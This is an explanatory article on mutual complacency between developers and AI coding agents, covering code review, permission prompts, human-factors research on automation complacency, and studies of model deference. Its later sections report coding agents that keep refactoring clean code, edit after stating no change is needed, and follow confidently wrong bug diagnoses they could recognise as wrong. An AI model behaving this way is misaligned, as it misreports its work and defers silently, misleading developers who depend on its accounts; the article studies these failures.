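# Mutual complacency between developers and AI coding assistants

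## How developers work with AI coding assistants

An AI coding assistant is a program that writes or changes code for a software developer. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text and code to continue the text it is given. The first widely used assistants, in the early 2020s, completed the line a developer was typing. Since 2025, many developers have given assistants whole tasks, described in ordinary language. Assistants make mistakes, so developers who use them also have to check the code for errors. Mutual complacency is a hypothesis about how this checking changes over months of use, and evaluating it requires knowing where the checking happens.

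One example is a small repair to a website's login function, the code that takes an email address and a password and looks for a matching account. Some customers complain that they can't log in when they capitalize their address differently from when they signed up. Ana, who registered as Ana@example.com, can't log in as ana@example.com. The obvious fix is to convert the address a customer types to lower case before the function searches for the account.

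The obvious fix is also wrong if the database still holds addresses with capital letters, although the new line of code looks correct. The function would now search only for ana@example.com, while the stored address would still begin with a capital A. Ana could previously log in by typing her address exactly as stored, but after the fix she couldn't log in at all.

### Line completion

Line completion works inside the editor, the program in which developers write code. The developer opens the login function and starts a new line with `email =`. A moment later, the assistant suggests the rest of the line, `email.lower()`, in grey. The developer can press a key to accept the suggestion or type something else to dismiss it.

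When an assistant suggests a short line of code, the developer can catch an error by reading it. This takes very little effort because the line is short and the developer already had something in mind to compare it with. Reading the line would reveal a wrong variable name but not the problem with Ana's account, because the evidence for that problem is in the database, and the developer has to think of looking there.

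### Chat

With a chat assistant, the developer pastes in the function, describes the complaint and gets back an explanation and a rewritten function. The rewrite may differ from the original in more places than the developer expected. To see where, developers use a diff, a display that sets the new version of the code against the old one and marks every line that the change removes or adds:

```diff
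 def log_in(email, password):
-    account = find_account(email)
+    account = find_account(email.lower())
+    if account is None:
+        return "No account has this address"
     return check_password(account, password)
```

The minus sign marks the removed line, and the plus signs mark the added ones. The first added line is the fix. Nobody requested the other two, and they are harmful because a stranger could now enter one address after another and learn from the error message who has an account. A developer reading the diff can catch this mistake because it is visible there, but is much less likely to catch the mistake about stored capital letters.

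Running tests might expose the problem. A test is a short piece of code that runs other code on a known input and compares the result with the correct one. Suppose the developer writes a test that creates an account for ben@example.com and logs in as Ben@example.com, and it passes. A test that created the account with the capital letter would fail, but somebody has to think of that case first. If the assistant writes both the fix and the test, the same oversight can end up in both.

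Coding assistants explain their code fluently partly because of how companies train the underlying models. After a model has learned to predict text and code, people rate or compare its answers, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Raters sometimes prefer a pleasing answer to a correct one, which may be part of the reason coding models defer to developers.

### Coding agents

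A coding agent edits files and runs commands over many steps without waiting for instructions at each one. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, define it as a language model combined with a "generic coding harness", the software that supplies the model with files and carries out its actions. Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot CLI are examples. When the developer types one sentence about customers and capital letters, the agent searches the project for the login function, reads the files around it, changes the code, runs the tests, reads any error messages and changes the code again.

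Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's own agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. Each prompt led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as done, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. These shares are rough because they come from a model's reading of the transcripts. Prompts from users with more expertise in the task led to about 12 actions, compared with five for novices, so the people best placed to check an agent's work also have the most to check per prompt.

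In the login case, the developer has decided that capitals should not matter. The agent makes every decision after that, including whether to change the stored addresses, unless the developer steps in. Developers can step in with agents in two ways that the simpler tools don't allow.

Many agents offer plan approval, a mode in which they read the project but change nothing until the developer accepts a written plan. A good plan for the login fix would convert the typed address to lower case, do the same on the sign-up page, convert the addresses already in the database and add tests. A developer who knows the system may notice if the plan leaves out the database, and can correct it in one sentence. If the plan includes the database, the developer can ask what will happen to two customers whose addresses differ only in their capitals. The code may still depart from the approved plan.

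The other is the permission prompt, a request for the developer to approve one action before it runs. The agent stops and shows the proposed command or edit, and the developer allows or refuses it. One prompt might be for running the tests, which is harmless, and the next for a command that rewrites every address in the customer database, which may be hard to undo. The two prompts can look much alike and take the same keystroke to approve.

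Because the prompts interrupt developers, agents also let them set allow-rules, which are standing permissions for actions of a given kind. A narrow rule might cover only the command that runs the tests. A rule that covers every command removes the check. Even without allow-rules, permission prompts guard mainly against harmful actions. A developer could review every prompt with perfect care and still end up with a login function that shuts Ana out, because none of the actions that produced it was dangerous.

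When the agent stops, it leaves a summary of its work and a diff, which may now span several files. The developer can read the diff, rerun the tests or try logging in by hand, but can also read only the summary.

### Pull requests and code review

Most teams review code before it reaches customers. The developer or the agent saves the change as a commit, a recorded step in the project's history, and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the project's main version. The pull request includes the diff and a description, and it often triggers automated tests. During code review, someone other than the author reads the diff, asks questions, requests changes, and approves or rejects the merge.

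The reviewer sees the change for the first time and may remember more of the code's history. Someone who remembers that the sign-up page used to store addresses exactly as customers typed them would see the problem with the login fix at once. After the merge, a customer is likely to be the next person to find the error. A developer who works alone may have no reviewer, which leaves only the earlier checks.

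When Ververs and colleagues surveyed 242 people in August and September 2026, nearly all of them, users and non-users of agents alike, agreed that developers must answer for an agent's mistakes. The sample was largely German and does not represent any wider population. The same paper looked at four prominent early adopters in 2025, who split their agents' work into pieces small enough to review and checked it more closely when more was at risk.

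Careful review is harder to keep up as the volume of code grows. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) tracked 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms. They used differences in when the firms adopted AI tools to estimate the tools' effects. Agents raised coding productivity, but review became the bottleneck. Reviews took longer, drew more comments and sent a larger share of changes back for revision. The extra comments and revisions suggest that reviewers at these firms were still checking the code.

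Some code reviewers are now AI agents. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, in which 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review code that those same agents wrote. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. The survey was sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. Anthropic's Claude Code team is an extreme case, with the model writing roughly 90% of the code. *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that one of the team's pull requests went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight.

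### How widely developers use agents

By mid-2026, a large share of developers had recently started using coding agents at work. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers worldwide from May to July for *AI Coding Agents* (2026). It found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. *Agents on a leash* (2026), published in May by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, reports lower figures. Among all respondents, who included people in other jobs, 59% used agents at work at any frequency, up from 31% a year earlier. Among developers, 40% used them daily.

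How much code the agents write is harder to establish because each source counts something different. In the JetBrains survey, developers estimated that, on average, agents had fully written about 47% of the code they produced in the previous month, while 38% was written with some AI assistance and 27% entirely by hand. The shares add up to more than 100% because respondents chose from ranges. Individual answers varied widely. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports that about 22% of all developers, and about a quarter of senior developers, left more than four-fifths of their code to agents.

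Records of actual work also support this. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs, and found that agents wrote 55% of the committed lines. *AI in engineering* (2026), by DX, a company that measures developers' productivity, reports that AI wrote more than half of all merged code in the second quarter of 2026. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The same article notes that the share for the whole industry remains unmeasured. About half seems a reasonable guess for professional developers, with large differences between individuals.

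GitHub, the largest platform for hosting code, found that more than 40% of the pull requests opened there in September 2026 began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. That came to 110 million in one month, about six times the March number, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). The true share is probably higher because the count covers only agents that GitHub could detect, as Rojas (2026) points out in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. Rojas also reports that about 87% of the agent-started pull requests changed more than one file, compared with 79% of the rest, so reviewers more often had more than one file to check.

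Measurements made outside GitHub show less agent use than the company reports. On 1 December 2026, Amplifying (2026), which publishes a daily index of coding agents, found a visible agent mark on 17.8% of the 1,990 most recent public pull requests. GitHub's activity totals generally include private projects, and the company can presumably detect use that leaves no public mark, which may account for much of the gap. An earlier study, *Agentic Much* (2026), searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of agents, such as co-author credits on commits, and estimated that 22% to 29% of the projects had adopted agents by late February. Going by GitHub's growth figures, that estimate is already out of date.

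### The loop hypothesis

The hypothesis is that a developer who comes to trust a coding assistant checks its work less, while the assistant tends to go along with the developer rather than object. Hearing few objections would strengthen the developer's trust, and the developer's ready approval would make the assistant more likely to keep agreeing. Over months of use, errors would pass unnoticed and the developer would become less able to find them.

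## Trust, reliance and complacency

The loop hypothesis depends on two assumptions that may not hold: that developers who trust an assistant more will check its work less, and that checking less is a mistake. Trust is an attitude, and it may not determine how much a developer actually checks. A busy developer may also have good reasons to leave some code unchecked. Researchers who studied pilots, ship crews and factory operators worked out terms for these differences long before coding assistants existed.

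### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as a person's attitude that someone else or a machine will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. For instance, a developer trusts a coding agent when they believe it handles login code well. Reliance is the act of using the agent's output without independently doing or checking the work. The developer relies on the agent when they merge its fix for a login bug without checking it against the addresses in the database.

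Lee and See use a framework from social psychology to describe the steps between trust and reliance. People form beliefs about a machine from experience and from what they hear. Those beliefs produce an attitude, the attitude leads to an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour only if circumstances allow. Workload, lack of time and confidence in one's own skill can change the outcome. A developer who distrusts the agent may still merge its fix unread because customers can't log in, while another who trusts it completely may read every line because the team requires it.

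Research on coding assistants has often treated trust and reliance as the same thing. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, searched 2,670 papers from leading software engineering conferences and journals. Only 58 mentioned trust in the title or abstract, and papers in the field rarely defined it. Some studies measured trust by the acceptance rate, the share of an assistant's suggestions that developers accept. Baltes and colleagues object that time pressure, the task and the stakes also affect what developers accept, and that many developers distrust the accuracy of AI assistants but still use them.

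### Calibrated reliance

Relying on automation too much or too little can do damage. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Lee and See also describe paper mill operators who undermined the benefits of automated controllers by rejecting them.

Lee and See use the word calibration for how well trust matches what the machine can do. Trust can also be too coarse. If an agent improves a great deal and the developer's trust barely moves, the trust has low resolution. If the developer trusts the agent equally for every kind of work, the trust has low specificity. Such a developer might judge the agent correctly on average and still expect far too much of it on database work.

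Reliance is calibrated when it rises and falls with the assistant's reliability on the task. A developer might accept the assistant's new wording for an error message after a glance, but check the stored addresses before accepting a change to the login function, because the assistant has overlooked stored data before.

A developer can review the right number of changes but choose the wrong ones. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes between the loss caused by relying on an AI too much or too little and the loss caused by failing to tell when the AI or the person is the better judge. Suppose an agent makes 100 changes in a week, 20 of which touch customer data, and the developer has time to review 20. If the developer picks the 20 shortest diffs, the reviews may do little good, and counting them would not reveal the problem.

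*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites experiments in which people underestimated how reliable an imperfect aid was, possibly because they expected it to be flawless and gave each error too much weight. It also notes that people often use flawed aids anyway to save effort for other tasks. A developer could therefore distrust a coding agent and still accept its work without checking it.

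### Complacency, automation bias and habituation

Complacency means checking less than the assistant's reliability and the consequences of errors warrant. Suppose an agent has twice overlooked stored data in a project, and a mistake in its fix to the login function would lock out thousands of customers. A developer who reads only the agent's summary before merging the fix is complacent. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, quotes a similar definition from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects incident reports in the United States. That definition refers to self-satisfaction and to an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". The hardest part of identifying complacency is usually showing that the assumption was unjustified.

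Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, which psychologists call an error of commission, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, which they call an error of omission. For example, a developer notices a capital letter in a customer's stored address and asks the assistant about it. The assistant replies that the database holds only lower-case addresses, and the developer believes the reply over the record on the screen. This is an error of commission, even though the developer looked at the evidence. It would be an error of omission if the developer missed the capital letter because an AI reviewer had left no comment on the change.

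Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to a prompt or warning because they have seen it many times. Suppose a developer has allowed the agent to run the tests forty times today. The next permission prompt is for a command that rewrites every address in the database, and the developer approves it without reading it. Habituation doesn't require trust. A developer who distrusts the agent may also stop reading its prompts, because there are so many and nearly all are harmless.

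### How complacency can build up

Researchers had mostly studied complacency and automation bias separately until Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Their integrated model describes how complacency can grow without anyone deciding to be careless.

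Complacency starts with a readiness to rely on the machine, which depends on how inclined the person is to trust machines, how well this one has worked so far, and how much else there is to do. A developer who is ready to rely on the agent gives it the login fix and turns to another bug report. Their attention moves to that report, so even if they scroll through the agent's diff, they are thinking about something else.

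When a developer skips checking an agent's work, usually nothing bad seems to happen, either because the agent was right or because nobody has noticed the error yet. Either way, the developer has saved time with no apparent harm. Parasuraman and Manzey liken the result to "learned carelessness", in which people drop a precaution because skipping it has caused them no trouble. The developer becomes more willing to rely on the agent, pays less attention next time, and again sees no problem. Noticing a failure lowers the developer's trust and makes them pay more attention again.

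The same thing happens outside computing. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article by an aviation safety consultancy, describes a near miss on the railway near Doncaster, England, in May 2015. A team of track workers had walked back from their work site without incident while trains were running, and assumed they could do it again after lunch. The whole team later agreed that complacency had played a part.

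Track workers can see a train coming, but the defect in the login fix stays hidden until someone like Ana tries to log in. Her complaint may go to a support desk and never reach the developer, so a developer who hears no complaints for a month has only weak evidence that the agent's code was good.

Complacency, as Parasuraman and Manzey describe it, can develop with any reliable machine, including an autopilot that never expresses an opinion. The mutual complacency hypothesis adds a second reason that problems may go unmentioned, which is that the assistant seldom objects.

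### The experiments behind the model

Much of the evidence comes from laboratory simulations of a cockpit. In 1993, Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published experiments in which participants kept a marker on a target and managed fuel by hand, while an automated system handled engine faults and sometimes missed one. Participants caught fewer of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. They did well when watching the system was their only task. Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded in their review that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

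Reports from real flights also suggest that attention matters. Gawron describes Jones and Endsley's analysis of 143 aviation incidents from 1986 to 1992. Failure to monitor was the main problem, and the most frequent reason for it was distraction by another task. Over-reliance on automation was a separate, less frequent reason.

Some people seem more prone to complacency than others. In a 2001 experiment by Prinzel and colleagues, which Gawron also describes, 40 students completed a questionnaire about their attitudes to automation and then two 40-minute sessions. Students with above-median scores were worse at noticing when the automated system failed, but they were also worse at keeping a marker on target by hand. Students' questionnaire scores also correlated strongly (0.71) with how often they reported everyday lapses such as missing road signs. General inattention could therefore explain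 much of the result.

Expertise offers only limited protection against complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both novices and experts, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. They also found that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals. In an experiment by Riley that Gawron reviews, participants could hand a simple sorting task to an automated aid. When the aid began to fail, a third of the participating pilots kept using it throughout.

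*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer simulation in which many simple connected units learn from experience. The simulation reproduced the decline in monitoring, the effects of task complexity and varying reliability, and the benefit of returning control to the operator from time to time. If a simple learning system behaves this way, self-satisfaction is probably not needed to explain why people do.

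These findings make it plausible that experienced developers become complacent too, but reviewing code differs from monitoring a cockpit display. A pilot who looks away may miss a signal permanently, while a developer can reread the code later. A fault on a display is also easier to recognise than the problem with Ana's account. A lapse in attention may therefore do less harm in coding than in a cockpit, but a superficial check may do more. Laboratory sessions last only hours, so they can't show what happens over months.

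### Moray and Inagaki's objection

Most of these experiments judge people by the failures they miss. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that this is the wrong standard. Someone with several things to watch has to divide their attention, and will miss some failures even if they divide it optimally. They are complacent only if they check less often than the optimal rate, so researchers have to work out that rate first. Aerossurance's article quotes Moray and Inagaki's complaint that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when poor design may be responsible.

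In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) calculated the optimal way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task and compared it with data from earlier experiments. Participants whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored less efficiently than the others. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas learned carelessness would have made it less efficient. Poor monitoring in the laboratory may therefore come partly from people still learning how often to check the automation.

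Some people still fall short when judged against an optimal standard. *Supervisory sampling and control*, a NASA-archived study, had people predict a changing signal when each look at it had a cost. Their behaviour departed from the optimal strategy in several consistent ways.

People can also check automation too much. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) repeats Moray and Inagaki's point and adds that extensive cross-checking does not always help. People often make results worse when they intervene in automation to improve them. A suspicious developer can do this by "correcting" code that was right.

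### When a check is worth its cost

A little arithmetic makes the objection exact. Let *p* be the chance that a change contains a defect, *s* the chance that a check finds an existing defect, *L* the loss avoided by finding the defect now, and *c* the cost of checking.

Without a check, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With a check, the developer pays *c* for certain, and a defect still gets through with probability 1 − *s*. The expected cost is then *c* + *p* × (1 − *s*) × *L*. Checking is the cheaper choice when

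*p* × *s* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to spend 15 minutes testing a login fix on real customer records. One in ten changes like this has a defect, the test would find seven in ten of these, and finding one now saves five hours of work later. The expected saving is 0.10 × 0.7 × 300 minutes, or 21 minutes, which is more than the 15 minutes the test takes, so the developer should run it.

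Now suppose a better model halves the chance of a defect to 5%. The expected gain falls to 10.5 minutes, and the developer should not check. The break-even point is a defect rate of about 7%. Other changes to the numbers matter just as much:

| Situation | *p* | *s* | *L* | Expected gain | *c* | Check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login fix | 10% | 0.7 | 5 hours | 21 min | 15 min | Yes |
| Login fix by a better model | 5% | 0.7 | 5 hours | 10.5 min | 15 min | No |
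| The same, with a quicker way to check | 5% | 0.7 | 5 hours | 10.5 min | 10 min | Yes |
| Login fix, developer unfamiliar with the code | 10% | 0.4 | 5 hours | 12 min | 15 min | No |
| Command that rewrites every address | 1% | 0.7 | 40 hours | 16.8 min | 15 min | Yes |

A developer who stops checking changes after a better model arrives will miss more of the remaining defects. About 50 in 1,000 changes would be defective, but checking all 1,000 would take 250 hours and save only 175, so the developer was right to stop. Someone who counted only missed defects might still call the developer complacent.

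A developer who is unfamiliar with the code is a more worrying case. This person finds fewer defects, so each check is less useful and skipping it is the correct choice in isolation. If long reliance on an assistant weakens a developer's ability to find errors, the developer may have good reason to check even less. The sensible response would be to bring in someone who knows the code or to find a better check.

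People do seem to respond to these costs and benefits. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five studies in which 731 participants solved mazes with a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI's explanations were easier to check and when a correct answer paid more. An explanation also reduced the number of wrong answers they accepted on hard mazes, where working alone took a lot of effort, but made no difference on easy ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a strategic choice, and that people can choose differently even without forcing functions, which are interface steps that make them think before accepting an answer.

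Conditions in code review often discourage careful checking. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) considers a reviewer who has to reconstruct a program's behaviour across several files and guess at unwritten requirements, for whom the cost-benefit model predicts a shallow review. A longer explanation from the agent can make matters worse. It raises *c* because the reviewer has more to read, but leaves *s* unchanged because the reviewer still has no way to test whether the code is right.

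### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats each check in isolation, but the developer also learns from a check how reliable the assistant is, which helps with later decisions. Thomas Sheridan's 1970 paper *On how often the supervisor should sample* calculated, for a similar problem, how long someone overseeing a process should wait between checks to get the greatest benefit. Occasional checks can be worthwhile even when the rule favours skipping them, because the assistant may have become less reliable since the last one.

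A developer who rarely checks can also underestimate the defect rate. Suppose an agent makes 200 changes, 20 of them defective, and the developer checks 40 at random. About four of those 40 will be defective, and the developer will find about three. If they divide those three by all 200 changes instead of the 40 they checked, they will put the defect rate at 1.5%. At that rate, a check like the one above would be worth about three minutes, so the developer stops checking.

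The developer should have divided by the 40 changes they checked and allowed for the defects their checks missed. That gives a rate of about 11%, close to the true 10%, and at that rate checking is clearly worthwhile. Learned carelessness can arise this way in a developer who is trying to be sensible, because they correctly apply the rule to an estimate that their own lack of checking has distorted.

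### What an observer needs to know

Before calling a developer complacent, an observer needs reasonable estimates of four quantities: the defect rate, the chance that checking finds a defect, the loss avoided by finding it, and the effort of checking. The defect rate has to be for the same kind of change, since an agent with a low average rate may still do poor work on databases. The chance of finding a defect depends on the developer and the method of checking. The loss avoided is smaller if later tests or a colleague's review would have caught the problem anyway. The effort of checking includes any other work the developer would have had to put aside. Session logs show what developers approved, but they seldom contain this information.

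Company accounts raise a similar difficulty. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) proposes a measure called the Verification Tax, which is the total cost of automated tests, review, security checks and rework divided by the cost of generating the code. A low figure could mean that a team checks efficiently, or that people skip tests and approve changes without reading them, which the paper warns can be dangerous.

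Aerossurance's article summarises a proposal by the safety specialist Gemma Innes-Jones to stop using the word "complacency" and ask whether the person failed to see a risk, or saw it and accepted it. A developer who thought the defect rate was 1.5% when it was 10% failed to see the risk, and better records of past defects would help. Those records would do little for a developer who knew the rate and merged the change anyway to meet a deadline.

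Rough numbers are sometimes enough to judge whether a developer is being complacent. Reading the permission prompt for the command that rewrites every address takes perhaps ten seconds. Suppose a mistake would take 40 hours to repair, and a developer who read the prompt would spot it only half the time. Reading the prompt is then worthwhile unless the agent gets such commands wrong less than once in 7,200 attempts. Few developers could have good grounds for believing the agent is that reliable, so an observer can fairly call it complacent to allow the command unread.

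## Deference in coding models

A model defers when it acts on the user's view or request despite having evidence against it. A coding assistant's evidence includes the code it has read, the results of any tests it has run, and general knowledge from training. The loop hypothesis assumes that coding models defer often. If they readily objected to mistakes, their objections would remind developers to check.

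A coding assistant should usually do what the developer asks, since one that argued about every request would be useless. Any test for deference therefore has to distinguish it from ordinary instruction-following.

### Where instruction-following ends

Suppose the developer fixing Ana's login asks the agent to name every new variable in Portuguese, although the rest of the project uses English. This is odd, and the agent might mention that Portuguese names will confuse colleagues. But an agent that uses them is following instructions, because the developer is entitled to decide how the code looks and the agent has no evidence that they are wrong about what they want.

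Suppose the developer tells the agent that customers can't log in because `check_password` mishandles capital letters, but the agent has read the code and the evidence points to the address lookup. The developer has made a factual mistake, and an agent that rewrites `check_password` without comment is deferring to it. If the agent explains the problem with the lookup and the developer still wants the password code rewritten, the agent is carrying out an informed decision.

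An insecure request is harder to classify. A developer might ask the agent to remove the limit on failed password attempts. If they understand the risk and only want this for an hour on a test machine, the agent can reasonably comply. But they may have forgotten that the live site uses the same setting. If the agent has seen this in the project's files and removes the limit without mentioning it, the agent is deferring. The same edit can be reasonable compliance or deference, depending on what the developer knows, and the agent usually has to guess.

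*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes three conditions for sycophancy: the user expresses a belief or preference, the model moves towards it, and the model gives up some independent judgement in doing so. The Portuguese names meet only the first two. The silent rewrite of `check_password` meets all three, because the definition covers a model that proceeds as if a false premise were true. The definition also covers a model that endorses a correct view without evaluating it. Researchers can rarely detect this from the outside, which is one reason to test models with users who are wrong.

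Researchers don't agree on the terms. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) finds the concept of sycophancy ambiguous across alignment research, and cites a paper whose authors replaced "sycophancy" with "agreeableness bias" between two drafts. Percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

A coding model can show deference through sycophancy in what it writes to the user, such as praising a wrong diagnosis, or through over-compliance in what it does to the code, such as rewriting a function that needs no change. An agent can do one without the other. For example, it might correctly reply that `check_password` is fine and then rewrite it anyway. The developer can ignore a flattering reply, but somebody has to review an unnecessary edit and maintain it after the merge.

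### Asking agents to refactor clean code

Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does, for instance by splitting a long function into shorter ones. A programmer can always find something else to rearrange, so an agent has to judge when to stop. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026) used this open-endedness to measure over-compliance.

The study used 60 Java codebases that needed little or no work. Fifty were textbook algorithms of 13 to 229 lines, and ten were top-graded student assignments, the largest about 2,000 lines. The study tested two agents with five models, all at high reasoning effort. Codex ran GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, and Claude Code ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8.

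Another language model played the developer. It prompted the agent to refactor further in each of ten turns and was instructed never to specify what to change, where, why or how. The agent kept the whole conversation and its earlier edits, so it had a record of having already refactored the code. There were 3,000 turns in total.

One round of editing was probably justified. Automated measures of code quality improved sharply after the first turn and then levelled off, while the parts of the programs became more dependent on one another. An agent with good judgement should therefore have stopped editing after the first turn. Every model kept editing well beyond that, and agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of the 3,000 turns (about 15%).

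Jiang and colleagues defined six signals of over-compliance. Pre-stop churn is the number of lines an agent added, deleted or edited up to its first turn without an edit, divided by the number of lines in the original code. A churn of 9 on a 100-line program means 900 changed lines. Post-stop churn is the same calculation for all later turns. For the third signal, they took the turns in which the agent wrote something like "no further changes are needed" and calculated the share in which it edited the code anyway. The other three signals concern named parts of the program, such as functions: how many the agent added and later removed, how many it deleted and later restored, and how often it returned to parts it had already changed.

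On the 50 algorithms, the averages were:

| Model | First turn without an edit | Pre-stop churn | Edited despite writing that no change was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 3 | 9.4 | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 5 | 8.2 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | near 10 | 9.5 | 4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | near 10 | 20.5 | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 31.0 | 16% |

The multiples are so large partly because the programs were small. On the student assignments, pre-stop churn ranged from 0.47 to 0.88, which is still equivalent to rewriting about half to nearly all of a program that had earned a top grade.

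Claude Opus 4.8 stopped earliest on the algorithms, but when the requests continued, it started again and changed 6.7 times the original number of lines, more than any other model. GPT-5.4 never stopped on the algorithms before the last turn. It also undid much of its own work, adding and later removing an average of 13 parts per program.

The agents sometimes objected clearly. In 378 of the 454 turns without an edit, the agent explicitly declined. In 275 it asked for a concrete goal, which is probably the most useful reply to a developer who keeps asking for unspecified improvements. But the agents objected late, and often dropped their objections when the developer repeated the request.

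The figures for agents that edited despite writing that no change was needed are less reliable. Jiang and colleagues found these statements with a keyword detector, and scored the detector by how often the turns it flagged contained no edit. It flagged about 600 turns, of which 430 had no edit. The score counts the other 170 or so as detector errors, but the signal counts the same turns as contradictions. Some probably are, but in others the agent may have made a small edit and then correctly written that nothing more was needed.

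The main limitation is the simulated developer. Jiang and colleagues chose a demanding user as a worst case, modelled on people who direct agents in ordinary language without reading the changes closely. Somebody who asks ten times for more refactoring fairly clearly wants more edits, so the agents were arguably, in part, following instructions. Few real developers would behave like this, and the results can't show how often agents make needless edits in ordinary work.

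Jiang and colleagues also varied the conditions in smaller experiments. Pre-stop churn went up when the simulated developer acted like an expert and gave concrete directions, but this is weak evidence of deference, since an agent should normally follow concrete directions. Raising or lowering GPT-5.5's reasoning effort on one program didn't stop the editing. Agents also kept editing on large open-source projects such as Elasticsearch and Spring Boot, sometimes changing thousands of lines in a single turn. The researchers did not check whether the programs still worked afterwards, and they tested only Java.

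### Following a wrong diagnosis

The refactoring requests were pointless but contained no false claims. Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026), in *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, tested what happens when the developer is wrong about the cause of a bug. They asked five models to repair 538 short Python programs, each with a bug and a set of tests. A model received a correct diagnosis, a confident wrong one, or none.

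One of the programs crashed because it called a function named `to_back`, which the programmer had misspelled as `to_backt` when defining it. According to the wrong diagnosis, the fault was in the code that handled right turns. Qwen3-Coder followed this diagnosis, rewriting that code and leaving the misspelling in place, so the program still crashed.

The number of programs that passed all their tests fell for every model:

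| Model | Repaired with correct diagnosis | Repaired with wrong diagnosis | Repaired only with correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 518 (96%) | 459 (85%) | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 485 (90%) | 323 (60%) | 175 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 484 (90%) | 353 (66%) | 147 |
| GLM-5 | 466 (87%) | 302 (56%) | 187 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 397 (74%) | 313 (58%) | 118 |

Jaiswal and colleagues call this "Blind Obedience", which is too strong. Every model repaired more than half of the programs despite the wrong diagnosis, which required finding the real bug. Still, the wrong diagnosis did considerable harm. When given one, GLM-5 failed on 40% of the programs it could repair with a correct diagnosis. For GPT-5.3 Codex, the share was 13%.

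Some of that drop may have nothing to do with deference. A correct diagnosis is a hint, and without it a model may fail simply because the bug is hard to find. It is fairer to compare a wrong diagnosis with none. According to the paper's main text, which names no exceptions, a wrong diagnosis did more damage than none, but the chart's caption makes this claim only for Qwen3-Coder, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The evidence of deference is therefore weaker for GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

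In a separate question, Jaiswal and colleagues showed each model the buggy program and the wrong diagnosis again, and asked whether the diagnosis identified the real cause. The models overwhelmingly answered that it did not, although they had repaired fewer programs when given it. This suggests that they could have detected the mistake if the task had called for it.

Rejecting a wrong diagnosis when asked about it doesn't prove that the models had detected the error while coding. Asking whether a diagnosis is right invites doubt, whereas asking for a repair does not. The researchers also describe asking this question only about wrong diagnoses. A model that rejected every diagnosis would have scored perfectly, so the test needed some correct ones for comparison.

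Several other choices made deference more likely. Jaiswal and colleagues set reasoning to "low" for GPT-5.3 Codex and "none" for the other models, on the grounds that companies do this to save money. The models had to return only code, so they could not explain an objection or ask a question. The researchers also planted the wrong diagnoses. The paper says people wrote them, but its appendix includes prompts for generating them. The prompts specify complete certainty and a real but irrelevant location in the code, whereas a real developer's mistaken diagnosis is often hesitant or partly right.

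The paper concludes that more reasoning would not help, but its evidence for this is thin. The researchers varied the reasoning level on 100 programs in the condition without a diagnosis. At higher levels, most models reached their text limit before producing any code. An experiment with a higher limit and a wrong diagnosis could come out differently.

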